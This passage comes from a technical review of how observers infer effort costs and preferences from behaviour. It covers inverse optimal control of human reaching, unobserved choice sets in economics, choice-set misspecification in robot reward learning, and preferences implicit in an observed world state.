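"Effort" can also mean mechanical work, metabolic energy or felt effort. Mechanical work is force times the distance moved in the direction of the force. Getting a 10 kg trolley from rest up to one metre per second takes 5 joules of work, and stopping it removes the same 5 joules. The net work is zero, while the absolute work, which counts braking as well as pushing, is 10 joules. Metabolic energy is the chemical energy that the body uses. A person holding a suitcase motionless does no mechanical work on it, but her muscles keep using energy. Felt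 effort is how hard a task seems to the person doing it.

Felt effort, energy use and the cost that best explains behaviour can differ. Ritz and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of effort are largely unrelated to bodily signals. They also note that metabolic demands should rise in proportion to muscle force, whereas a cost that rises with the square of the force fits people's behaviour better. With a proportional cost, pushing with 10 newtons for one second is as bad as pushing with 5 newtons for two. With a squared cost, the first is twice as bad. Ritz and colleagues suggest that part of the effort cost may come from planning itself, because penalising large commands helps the brain choose among many movements that would work equally well. The number $c$ therefore measures how strongly a person avoids large forces, and interpreting it as calories or discomfort would require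 further evidence.

### Working back from a movement to its cost

Researchers who study movement usually call this kind of inference inverse optimal control. They start with a recording of the body's positions. Berret and colleagues, for instance, put six reflective markers on the arm and head, tracked them 100 times a second and filtered out rapid fluctuations. Researchers then calculate joint angles from the markers, and velocities and accelerations from the changes in those angles. They convert the motion into torques using a model of the body, often with masses taken from standard tables.

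Next they list costs that the person might be minimising, such as squared torque or squared acceleration. Call them $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, and suppose that the person minimises a weighted sum of them. The computer tries a set of weights $w$, works out the best movement for those weights, compares it with the recording $y$ and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference:

$$\min_w \|\hat{y}(w) - y\|^2, \qquad \hat{y}(w) = \arg\min_z \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(z).$$

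This method is "bilevel" because the computer must solve a whole movement problem for each trial of the weights. The method can take days. If a cost is missing from the list, the method can't find it, and the weights on the listed costs will shift to compensate.

A popular shortcut uses the fact that no small change to the best movement can lower its cost. The observer inserts the recorded movement into this condition and looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying it, without solving for any movements. For the trolley, with $y$ as the distance from the mark, the condition is

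$$y + k\,\frac{d^4y}{dt^4} = 0.$$

With a perfect recording, this gives $k$ immediately. But suppose each position has a random error of one millimetre and the camera takes 100 pictures a second. If we calculate the fourth derivative from successive pictures, its error is typically about 800,000 m/s⁴. Its true value never exceeds 1 m/s⁴ if she starts a metre away and $k = 1$. The least-squares estimate of $k$ is then almost zero, as if she didn't mind effort. A longer recording with the same errors doesn't help. Smoothing does, but the estimate then depends on how much the observer smooths.

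Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, review the evidence against this shortcut. In simulations of a two-joint arm, very little noise was enough to produce completely different weights. Other researchers have proved that the method is statistically inconsistent, so with noisy data it may not reach the right weights however much there is. Many papers had used it anyway, and few recomputed the movement from the recovered weights to see whether it matched the person's.

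Bečanović and colleagues propose searching for the weights and a movement at the same time. This movement, rather than the noisy recording, must satisfy the optimality condition exactly, and the search keeps it as close as possible to the recording. In simulated reaching with a two-joint arm and five candidate costs, the method gave results equivalent to the bilevel method's in a fifteenth of the time and tolerated very large amounts of noise. A movement can satisfy the condition without being the best one, so in practice the search has to start from a movement that is already optimal for some set of weights. Because the movements were simulated, the tests can't show whether real people's costs are among the five.

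### Random errors and hidden commands

These methods look for one best movement and treat any variation around it as error. But the variation is useful evidence, because people move less precisely when they use more force, which gives them a reason to avoid large forces even if they don't mind effort.

Suppose a person slides a puck towards a target at distance $b$. If she aims to send it a distance $u$, it stops at $u$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma u$. Her expected cost is

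$$q\big[(b-u)^2 + \sigma^2u^2\big] + c\,u^2 = q(b-u)^2 + (c + q\sigma^2)\,u^2.$$

An observer can therefore infer only the sum $c + q\sigma^2$ from her average shot. With $q = 1$, $c = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the sum is 0.09 and the puck stops 8% short on average. An observer who ignores the noise attributes the whole shortfall to effort and infers $c = 0.09$, nearly twice the true value. If he also measures how much the stopping points vary, he can calculate $\sigma$ and recover $c = 0.05$.

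*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) includes this kind of noise in a model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The person in the model also sees imperfectly and acts on an estimate of where her hand is. The observer sees only the movement, or only its positions, and doesn't know what she saw, what she believed or what command she sent to her muscles.

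The method infers the costs without needing the person's commands as data. For each candidate set of costs, it first works out how she should act and update her estimate. It then goes through the recording one step at a time, keeping a probability distribution over what she currently believes. At each step, it predicts her next position from this distribution, compares the prediction with the recording, and revises the distribution. The best candidate is the one that makes the whole recording most probable.

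They tested it on simulated reaches with one joint, and estimated the costs of effort, final speed and final acceleration. The average error in the logarithm of a cost was 0.027, compared with 1.77 for a version that did not model the force-dependent noise. If these are natural logarithms, the costs were off by about 3% and a factor of nearly six, respectively. Giving the simpler version the correct average amount of noise reduced its error only to 0.70, which would be about a factor of two. In all these tests, they gave the method the true dynamics and noise.

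Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to real reaches by a rhesus monkey, using only the recorded hand positions. Reaches simulated with the inferred costs looked closely similar to the monkey's. But nobody knows the monkey's true costs, and the trolley example shows that movements can match even when their costs differ.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, extend the approach to nonlinear dynamics by using a linear approximation around the recorded movement. They estimate the amounts of motor and perceptual noise together with the costs of control and of final speed. For each of four tasks, they simulated 100 agents with different parameters, and 50 movements for each agent. The comparison method assumes a soft-optimal agent who sees perfectly, and fills in the missing controls by working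 backwards from successive states. This table gives the median relative error of the estimates:

| Simulated task | Straub and colleagues' method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 41% | 382% |

The comparison method lacks both the controls and a model of perception, so the table doesn't show how much the missing controls matter. Straub and colleagues also gave it the true controls, and its noise estimates were still poor, though they present this comparison only in plots. Their results suggest that a good model of the person can matter more than a record of her commands. They didn't test their own method with known controls, so the results don't show how much such a record would add to a good model. It should add something, because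 the force that moves a hand includes a random part, whereas the command includes only what the person intended. A record of commands would separate the intended part from the random part.

Perceptual uncertainty can also look like a preference for a place. In another simulation by Straub and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target in a partly lit room and sees its own position more clearly near the light. It first goes to the light to find out where it is, then to the target. The comparison method inferred that the agent liked that part of the room. Straub and colleagues' method correctly inferred that it had poor vision and almost no preference for the light. This contrast may not be typical. When they repeated the test with 100 agents, the two methods estimated the preference for the light about equally well, and only the estimates of vision differed greatly. But every agent in the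 repeat had at least some preference for the light, so the repeat didn't test the case that the comparison method had gotten wrong.

### Reaching for a bar

When people reach for a single point, several costs predict nearly the same path. A cost on jerk, which is how abruptly the hand's acceleration changes, and a cost on changes in joint torque both predict a fairly straight path with a smooth rise and fall in speed. Berret and colleagues therefore asked people to reach for a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, which they could touch at any height. The height they chose gave the researchers extra evidence.

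Twenty right-handed people closed their eyes and quickly touched a bar with a fingertip. Each made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, which gave 2,000 movements. Although nobody told them where to touch the bar, their choices were consistent. The best explanation of their average movements was a mixture of two costs, the absolute work done by the joint torques and the squared acceleration of the joints. This mixture fitted better than any single cost the researchers considered. The researchers' model did not include opposing muscles, so its energy cost covers mechanical work but not the energy spent tensing one muscle against another.

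Two recent studies analysed the same recordings and found little sign of the energy cost. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used data from two of the participants and seven candidate costs. They divided each reach into phases and let the weights differ between them. For the first person, whose reaches were used for fitting, the average error in the joint angles fell from 10.4 degrees with constant weights to 5.6 with eight phases. For the second, whose reaches were not used for fitting, the error was 11.5 degrees with constant weights, 7.9 with six phases and 8.2 with eight. Going from six phases to eight therefore improved the fit to the first person but not the prediction for the second. Joint acceleration was the main cost, especially at the start and end of a reach, and energy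 contributed only marginally.

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 15 participants and tested whether a single cost function could explain everyone's reaches from every posture. Joint acceleration dominated again, with a smaller contribution from changes in torque in the middle of the reach. Fitting each person and posture separately gave an average error of 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for the constant weights of Berret and colleagues.

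For the single shared cost function, they report an average error of 11.2 degrees, a reduction of about 27%. That average seems to be a mistake, because the errors given for the two joints are identical to those for one posture in the separate fits. The shared function's errors for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, about 20% lower than with the earlier weights. Notably, one function for everybody still did better than weights fitted to each person. But an error of 12.5 degrees at the shoulder would move the hand of an outstretched 70-centimetre arm by about 15 centimetres.

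Mehrdad and colleagues argue that when errors are as large as those of the 2011 weights, many combinations of costs fit equally badly, and the energy explanation "may simply not be identifiable". The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to their own findings. Their weights can change every two time steps, so a single recording would give only four measured joint angles for every seven weights. This is less of a problem for the shared cost function because it has to fit 75 recordings at once.

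*Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement from the optimal control viewpoint* also found little need for an energy cost. A mixture of costs predicted the hand's position with an average error of 5.5 centimetres, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.2 centimetres for a cost based only on the motion. A cost based only on energy did much worse, at 15.5 centimetres.

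Some of the acceleration penalty found in these studies may reflect a dislike of force, so the results don't show that people care about smooth movement and not about effort. For the trolley, a penalty on squared acceleration is equivalent to a penalty on squared force, so an observer who finds one has also found the other. The two are easier to tell apart in an arm, because gravity and posture affect the torques. Holding an arm out straight, for example, takes torque but no acceleration.

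A weight strapped to the wrist would help distinguish a cost on force from a cost on acceleration, because it changes the torques needed for a movement without changing the accelerations. The participants in the bar task wore no weight. *The Inactivation Principle* notes that typical features of reaching, such as nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speed profiles, stay the same when the mass changes. Either cost could explain this. In the trolley example, where the person minds only force, a heavier load stretches the movement out in time without changing its shape. The useful evidence is therefore in the timing, and researchers lose it if they rescale all movements to the same duration and compare only their shapes.

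### Value inferred from visible effort

An observer who can see how hard a movement is can infer how much someone wants the goal. Infants seem to do this before their first birthday. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that would jump over a higher barrier to reach one target than to reach another. When the character could later choose freely between the two, the infants looked longer if it went to the target it had been willing to make less effort to reach. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers concluded that the infants had expected it to choose the other target. They found similar results with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths, which makes it less likely that the infants were responding only to the height of the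 jumps.

The inference requires little information about effort. Suppose the character jumps a low barrier for the first target but refuses a medium one, and jumps a medium barrier for the second target but refuses a high one. The first target must be worth no more to it than the effort of a medium jump, and the second at least that much. This ranking holds as long as higher jumps take more effort, so the infants didn't need to know the character's mass or how strongly it disliked jumping.

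They had to assume that a higher barrier takes more effort, that the character could have made the jumps it refused, and that a given jump was equally hard whichever target lay behind it. The last assumption is reasonable when comparing one character's choices, but not when comparing two characters. If one character clears a high barrier and another refuses it, the second may want the target less, but it may also be heavier or dislike effort more.

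## Records of human choices when the options were not recorded

The infants in that study could see both targets and the barriers in front of them. A supermarket's purchase log gives an observer less information. It shows that a person bought brand A, but not whether brand B was on the shelf or whether she noticed it. Unlike the film of the hall, the log records what she did, but it omits her choice set, the options that were available to her and that she considered. A list of clicks also omits the choice set, and a GPS trace doesn't show which other roads a driver knew about.

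Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that someone could often have recorded the choice set but didn't, such as the colleges that admitted a student or the hospitals that a doctor offered a patient. In other cases, the set exists only in the person's head. No computer buyer knows every model for sale, and a sales record doesn't show which ones she knew. These sets can change from one choice to the next, whereas a physical limit such as a bad knee usually removes the same options every day.

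### One split, many preferences

Economists often describe such choices with a two-stage model, which they credit to a 1977 paper by Charles Manski. The person first ends up with a choice set $C$, with probability $\pi(C)$, and then picks from it. The log shows only the average over the sets that contain the option:

$$P(A) = \sum_{C \ni A} \pi(C)\,P(A|C).$$

Suppose a soft-optimal shopper with $\lambda = 1$ buys brand A on 70% of her visits and brand B on the other 30%. If both are always available, A must be worth $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$ units more to her than B. But she may be indifferent, and B may be in stock only 60% of the time. She then buys A on the 40% of visits when it is the only choice and on half of the rest, and $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Every row of this table fits the log perfectly:

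| A available | B available | Value of A minus value of B | Buys A if both are always available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 100% | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 40% | −1.10 | 25% |
| 80% | 100% | 1.95 | 87.5% |

In the third row she prefers B and buys it three times out of four when she can. We can make any preference fit the log by assuming that one brand or the other was scarcer, and a longer log with the same proportions wouldn't change that. If she notices everything on the shelf, the observer could work out which brand she prefers by using the shop's stock records to look only at visits when both brands were there.

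### What changes in the menu reveal

An observer who doesn't know which options a person noticed can still learn something from how her choices change when an option is removed. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay showed this in 2012, assuming that removing an option she hadn't considered doesn't change which others she considers.

Suppose a shop sells brands A, B and C, and a shopper always buys A. The shop then stops selling C, and she switches to B. The switch would make no sense if she considered every brand on sale, since A is still there. If removing a brand she hadn't considered would leave her choice unchanged, she must have been considering C. She bought A anyway, so she prefers A to C. The observer still can't rank A and B. She may have noticed A only because it stood next to C, or she may have noticed B only once C had gone.

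This assumption allows for many kinds of inattention, but it usually lets researchers rank only some of the options. Someone who buys A whenever it is available never makes the kind of switch that reveals a preference. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) used a more specific model of attention to obtain a complete ranking and the probability that the person considers each option. They need to see the person choose from every possible menu, and ten products make 1,013 menus of two or more. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, note that researchers had applied these ideas directly only in experiments, where they can control the menu.

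Repeated purchases by the same person, which ordinary logs often contain, can also help. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl report that Crawford, Griffith and Iaria showed in 2021 that an observer can recover preferences from such records if choice probabilities follow the exponential formula and each person's choice set stays the same over time.

Suppose many shoppers with the same preferences make the purchases in the 70/30 log. In one town, 40% of them use a shop that never stocks B, and the rest can buy either brand and are indifferent. In another town, everyone can buy either and prefers A by 0.85. If each shopper buys twice, 30% of those in the first town buy one of each, compared with 42% in the second. Shoppers who have bought both brands evidently have access to both, so the observer can look at their next purchases, which split 50/50 in the first town and 70/30 in the second. Under the exponential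 formula, other brands on the shelf don't affect the ratio of A to B.

The example assumes that the shoppers all have the same preferences. If 40% of them strongly preferred A and the rest were indifferent, their purchases would match those in the first town, even if every shop stocked both. If B were out of stock at random on 40% of days for everyone, each shopper's second purchase would be independent of the first, so both towns would have the same pattern.

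### Asymmetric responses to price

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes instead. Suppose the shopper usually buys brand A and looks at brand B with probability $\mu(p_A)$, which rises with the price of A. If she looks, she picks B with probability $s_B$. She therefore buys B with probability $P(B) = \mu(p_A)\,s_B$.

In standard models of someone who considers everything, raising A's price by a dollar moves as many purchases to B as raising B's price by a dollar moves to A. With limited attention, a rise in A's price has a second effect, because it prompts her to look around. The two responses then differ by

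$$\frac{\partial P(B)}{\partial p_A} - \frac{\partial P(A)}{\partial p_B} = \frac{d\mu}{dp_A}\,s_B = \frac{d\log\mu}{dp_A}\,P(B).$$

The observer can measure everything here except the change in attention, and so can solve for it. Suppose the indifferent shopper looks at B on 60% of visits, a dollar is worth 0.1 units to her, and each extra dollar on A's price raises $\mu$ by two percentage points. Raising B's price by a dollar moves 1.5% of her purchases to A, while raising A's price by a dollar moves 2.5% to B. The difference of one percentage point comes from the extra attention. Dividing it by B's 30% share of her purchases gives a proportional rise in attention of 3.3%, which matches the assumed rise of two points from 60%.

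This gives the change in attention but not its level. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl find the level by assuming that everyone looks around once the usual option becomes expensive enough. The observer can then add up the proportional increases in attention between the current price and that point. If they total 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, current attention is $e^{-0.51} \approx 60\%$. If the observer instead assumes a particular formula for attention, two prices for the usual option may be enough.

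The method also requires that a dollar matter equally whichever product she spends it on, and that the unobserved causes of attention be unrelated to those of preference. It can't detect limits that don't depend on the products' characteristics. If B is out of stock on 40% of days whatever the prices, the two responses are equal, as they would be if she considered everything. A very deep price cut could still reveal the problem, because she would buy B on at most 60% of visits even if it were almost free.

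Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model, in which the person notices each product with its own probability, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random selections of ten goods from the university bookstore, at random prices, and received one of the chosen goods. The researchers made expensive goods more likely to appear. They then hid the selections from the estimation method and compared its results with those from the true choice sets:

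| What the estimate assumes | Effect of one dollar on a good's value |
|---|---|
| Students considered all ten goods | −0.054 |
| Limited attention, fitted by maximum likelihood | −0.196 |
| Limited attention, fitted to the asymmetries | −0.157 |
| The true choice sets | −0.173 |

An observer who assumed that the students had seen everything would have concluded that they cared less than a third as much about price as they actually did. The students often bought expensive goods because those were the ones on the screen. The limited-attention estimates were much closer, although they were imprecise for the values of goods that seldom appeared. The researchers generated the selections from the same model they later fitted, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when attention works differently.

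They also studied 79,286 people with Medicare drug insurance in the United States, who had about 12 plans each to choose from. Almost 94% kept the plan they had the year before. A model in which everyone considers every plan can explain this only if switching is as unpleasant as paying $1,224. When the model allowed for limited attention, the estimate fell to $287. In that model, people considered an average of 1.97 plans, and only 15% looked beyond the one they already had. They also seemed to dislike financial risk, whereas under full attention they had seemed to like it. Nobody knows the true choice sets, so the $287 depends on the model. But people's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to those of rival plans, which is hard to explain if everyone was comparing all the plans.

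### Bounds with almost no assumptions about attention

Barseghyan and colleagues allow choice sets to form in any way, as long as each contains some minimum number of options. A person with at least two options never chooses the one she likes least. If 70% of shoppers buy A from a range of three brands, and each shopper notices at least two, then at most 30% can rank A last. This conclusion is weak, but it holds whatever determined which brands each shopper noticed, even if people tended to overlook brands they would have liked. If the minimum is one option, the data provide no information about preferences.

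Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to 111,890 American households that bought car insurance. Each household could choose a deductible, the part of a claim that it pays itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. Higher deductibles came with lower premiums, so the choices are evidence of how much the households disliked risk. They measured this dislike as the amount above $100, the expected loss, that a household would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

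When the only assumption was that every household considered at least three deductibles, the average was between $62 and $307, with 95% confidence. Stronger assumptions gave much narrower ranges that contradict each other. The average was between $115 and $117 if choice sets of a given size were equally likely to contain any combination of deductibles, but between $211 and $216 if each deductible had its own chance of being considered. The wider bounds ruled out the first of these two models.

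Many households apparently did not consider all five deductibles. About 15% chose the $200 deductible, which almost never makes sense for a household that considered all five. The company charged as much to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as from $200 to $100. A household willing to pay for the first reduction should therefore have wanted the second, which saves twice as much after an accident. If the number of deductibles a household considered was unrelated to its dislike of risk, the observed choices imply that at least 76% of households considered fewer than five.

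That figure also depends on the assumption that households carefully chose the best of the options they considered. Some may have misunderstood the prices or picked a deductible that sounded moderate. When Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for substantial random variation in how households valued each deductible, the data no longer ruled out that every household was indifferent to risk.

### Choice sets in reward learning

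The same problem arises when a machine infers a reward from human behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that all such inferences need the set $C$ of options from which the person chose and a "grounding function" $\psi$, which translates each option into something the robot can do, so that the reward applies to it. In the simplest case, the person is soft-optimal, which means she picks each option $c$ in $C$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(\psi(c))/\lambda}$.

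When someone switches a robot off, for example, her options are to press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's movements so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can infer that she prefers the first behavior. If she leaves it running, it may infer that she approves, but this would be a mistake if she couldn't reach the switch.

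Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have demonstrated. Nobody has to list these paths for her, so a single demonstration can be evidence about a huge number of alternatives. They warn that such a choice set is also risky, because the robot doesn't observe it and may get it wrong.

More data can make this mistake worse. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether a shopper likes A two units more than B or B two units more than A. If she buys A and the robot assumes that both were available, it becomes 88% confident that she prefers A. After ten such purchases, its odds that she prefers A are about 485 million to one. If the shop had stocked only A, the correct odds would still be even.

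Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, shows that current methods still usually start from a known set of options. In its basic model, a person in state $s$ chooses from a set of feasible actions that the researcher supplies. The survey describes a Google Maps project that estimated a route preference with 360 million parameters, and Rawat and Rust report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Such a model can be useful for recommending routes even if its estimates partly reflect which roads drivers know about rather than which they prefer. But if drivers avoid a quiet road only because they have never heard of it, a reward fitted to their trips will be low for that road, even though they might have welcomed the suggestion.

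### Which errors do the most harm

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, measured what happens when a robot is wrong about the choice set. They used four small grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from a random choice set. One robot inferred her reward using the correct set and another using a wrong one, and each then planned its own route. The table shows how far the second robot's true reward fell below the first's, averaged over 24 trials for each kind of error. A negative number means the error helped.

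| Robot's assumed choice set | Was the best route open to the person? | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her routes | Yes | 0.04 | |
| Adds routes she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 | |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Adds routes she didn't have | No | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 | 24.73 |

The last kind of error was by far the most harmful, because it can make the person's choice look like the worst one available. Suppose a traveller can choose only between a 9-hour flight and a 12-hour one, and takes the 9-hour flight. A robot that believes she could have had flights of 2, 4 or 9 hours will conclude that she likes long flights. If each hour is worth either plus or minus one unit to her, the evidence favours this wrong answer by about 1,240 to 1. If the robot had also included the 12-hour flight, the ratio would have fallen to 59 to 1, because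 someone who likes long flights would probably have taken that one.

Large losses were rare, however. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually planned an equally good route despite the mistake. A few extreme cases raised the average in the last row.

The opposite signs in the first two rows follow from a theorem about cases where the person would pick the same route from either of two choice sets. If assuming the first set when the second is correct makes the robot do worse, assuming the second when the first is correct must make it do better by the same amount. When the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. The experiment made them equally likely by choosing the sets at random, but, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, real people's choice sets aren't random.

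They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in the economic results, assuming that the Yale students had considered all ten goods made them appear much less sensitive to price than they were. The $1,224 switching cost also came from assuming a large set. A robot that assumes a large set is less likely to leave out the poor options that a person rejected, but it also treats good options she never had as ones she rejected.

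Freedman and colleagues found this in a fifth grid world, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. She took a long route through some lava. The robot inferred the wrong reward and lost 0.666 units, although it had only added options to her set.

### Whether behaviour is evidence of values

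If attention, habit and access influence what people do, their behaviour may not be evidence of their values at all. Barseghyan and colleagues write that the basic argument from choices to preferences "breaks down when choice sets are unobserved". Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, adds that the same hidden circumstances can affect both what people want and what they can choose. For example, a household with little cash may care more about avoiding a large bill but may be unable to afford the insurance policy that would prevent one. Averaging over many such households doesn't remove the problem.

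Jeon and colleagues take the more optimistic view that people constantly "leak" information about what they want, even when they aren't trying to communicate it. On this view, a choice is still evidence when the options are limited, although the limits change what it is evidence for. The bounds on risk aversion support this to some extent, since deriving them required assuming only a minimum number of options, with no account of how households came to consider them. Attention can also reflect values. Someone who finds insurance tedious may sensibly ignore other plans until her own becomes expensive, in which case her inattention is evidence of how much she values her time.

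Part of the disagreement is about facts that better records could supply. An online shop can log which products it displayed, which rules out the ones it didn't, but the log doesn't show which products the customer considered. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl make the same point about eye-tracking, which records where people look but not whether they are considering what they see.

Even with better records, someone would have to decide which inferred preferences should count as values. In the Medicare estimates, people who considered a plan reacted strongly to its premium and hardly at all to what they would pay for their drugs, although both are costs in dollars. A model has to include this difference to predict their choices, but an adviser who wants to help them should probably treat the two costs equally, because few people would say on reflection that a dollar matters more on one bill than on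 another. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl therefore allow some of the inferred preferences to be errors, and decide separately which ones to use when judging whether people are better off.

They needed such a judgment to evaluate a proposal to move people automatically to cheaper plans and let them switch back. If people kept their old plans because avoiding a switch was worth $1,224 to them, they would all switch back. If they kept them mainly through inattention, most would stay in the new plan. The estimates with limited attention imply that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones. Nobody had tried the policy when they wrote. Even if most people stayed in their new plans, that alone wouldn't show they were better off, because someone who never looks at her options will also stay in a plan that suits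 her badly.

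## Inferring preferences from a single observed state

A purchase log records what someone did, though not what options they had. An observer who enters an empty house sees only how people left things, not their actions or the path they took. People often draw conclusions from such evidence. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, models this as working out what an unseen person must have done.

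Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, apply the idea to robots. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that the robot would break by taking the shortest route. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, which suggests that she avoided it on purpose. The room also has carpets, but they would look the same whatever she thought of them, so they reveal almost nothing. A carpet that can show footprints is more informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that if such a carpet lies on the way to a goal and has no footprints, people have probably avoided it.

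### How much an intact vase shows

The strength of this evidence depends on two probabilities, that of the observed state if Alice has the preference and that of the same state if she is indifferent:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{state}\,|\,\text{she cares})}{P(\text{state}\,|\,\text{she is indifferent})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies his earlier odds that Alice cares about the vase by this ratio. Suppose she steps on the vase in half of her crossings if she is indifferent to it, and in one crossing out of 100 if she cares about it. The first two rows of the table follow from these invented figures. The other rows use invented figures for other things the observer might see.

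| Observed state | If she cares | If she is indifferent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact vase in her way, after one crossing | 99% | 50% | 2 |
| Intact vase in her way, after ten crossings | 90% | 0.1% | 926 |
| Intact vase in a corner she rarely visits, after ten crossings | 99.99% | 99% | 1.01 |
| House of cards on the table | 5% | 0.0001% | 50,000 |
| Oxygen in the air | 100% | 100% | 1 |

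If the observer starts with a 20% chance that she cares about the vase in her way, one crossing raises that probability to 33% and ten raise it to 99.6%. For the vase in the corner, the probability stays at about 20%.

*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021), a short introduction to their research, uses the example of a house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one before still knows not to knock it down, because it could only exist if someone had taken trouble to build it. Similarly, a mown lawn in August is strong evidence that someone wants the grass short, since grass grows unless somebody cuts it. Shah and colleagues note that their method can't infer that people care a great deal about oxygen, because it would be there whatever they did.

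The first probability can't exceed one, so the ratio is at most one divided by the probability of the state under indifference. However much Alice loves the vase, one crossing can't favour that explanation by more than two to one. But a state can be very improbable without being informative. A particular scatter of crumbs may have a chance of one in a billion, but if that chance is the same whether or not she likes crumbs, the ratio is one.

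Even a high ratio is only evidence that Alice is not indifferent to whether the vase breaks. She may value the vase, hate the sound of breaking glass or fear cutting her foot, and all three would lead her to leave it intact. The observer also needs to know what else she could have done. If a table had blocked the route over the vase, an intact vase would be no evidence of her preferences. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer who thought Bob had plenty of time would conclude that he doesn't mind the mess. They also point out that the state of a real room usually results from several people's actions, while their model has only one person.

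### Adding up the possible pasts

In a real room there are many ways in which Alice could have spent her time. Shah and colleagues assume that she is soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$, that she acted for $h$ steps without discounting, and that the robot knows the dynamics. Her reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $r(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ might count the broken vases and record whether she is on a carpet. The robot sees only the last state, $s_h$. To find its probability, we add up the probabilities of every past that ends there:

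$$p(s_h|\theta) = \sum_{s_0,a_0,\dots,s_{h-1},a_{h-1}} p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{h-1}\pi_t(a_t|s_t,\theta)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The method then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this probability as high as possible. It starts with a guess, works out how Alice would act with those weights, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the observed state:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(s_h|\theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts }\tau} p(\tau|s_h,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau|\theta).$$

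Each possible past $\tau$ has its own gradient, the one ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched that past happen. Because the robot sees only a single state, it averages these gradients, weighting each by how likely its past is given that state.

In a deterministic environment, the gradient for one past is the total of the features Alice met on that path, minus the expected total from the same starting point under the current weights. If the current weights imply that she breaks vases and the observed state rules this out, the gradient lowers the weight on broken vases. In a random environment, the formula has an extra term to correct for luck, because Alice didn't know which state her action would lead to.

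With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible action sequences. Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by using dynamic programming, which carries the probabilities and gradients forward one step at a time, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Suppose Alice makes a single crossing and can either walk through the spot where the vase stands, breaking it, or go round. If breaking it lowers her reward by $c$ units, the vase survives with probability $1/(1+e^{-c})$. This probability always rises with $c$, so the search would never stop, just as the unused stairs set no upper limit on the office worker's dislike of climbing. Shah and colleagues prevent this by adding a Gaussian prior, which makes large weights less plausible. With a mean of zero, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives $c = 0.40$, and one with a standard deviation of 10 gives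 $c = 3.36$. The size of the weight therefore comes mostly from the prior, although the intact vase determines its sign.

The reward in this model depends only on the state, so it does not penalise effort. A house of cards is still strong evidence that Alice wanted one, because an indifferent person would almost never take the right actions by chance. Jeon and colleagues propose a variant that can lose this information. They treat the observed state as Alice's choice from all possible states, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the average reward over the paths that lead to it. An indifferent person is then equally likely to reach every state. If the model has two states, a standing house and a heap of cards, the house is at most twice as likely if Alice wanted it as if she was indifferent.

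### Combining the result with an instruction

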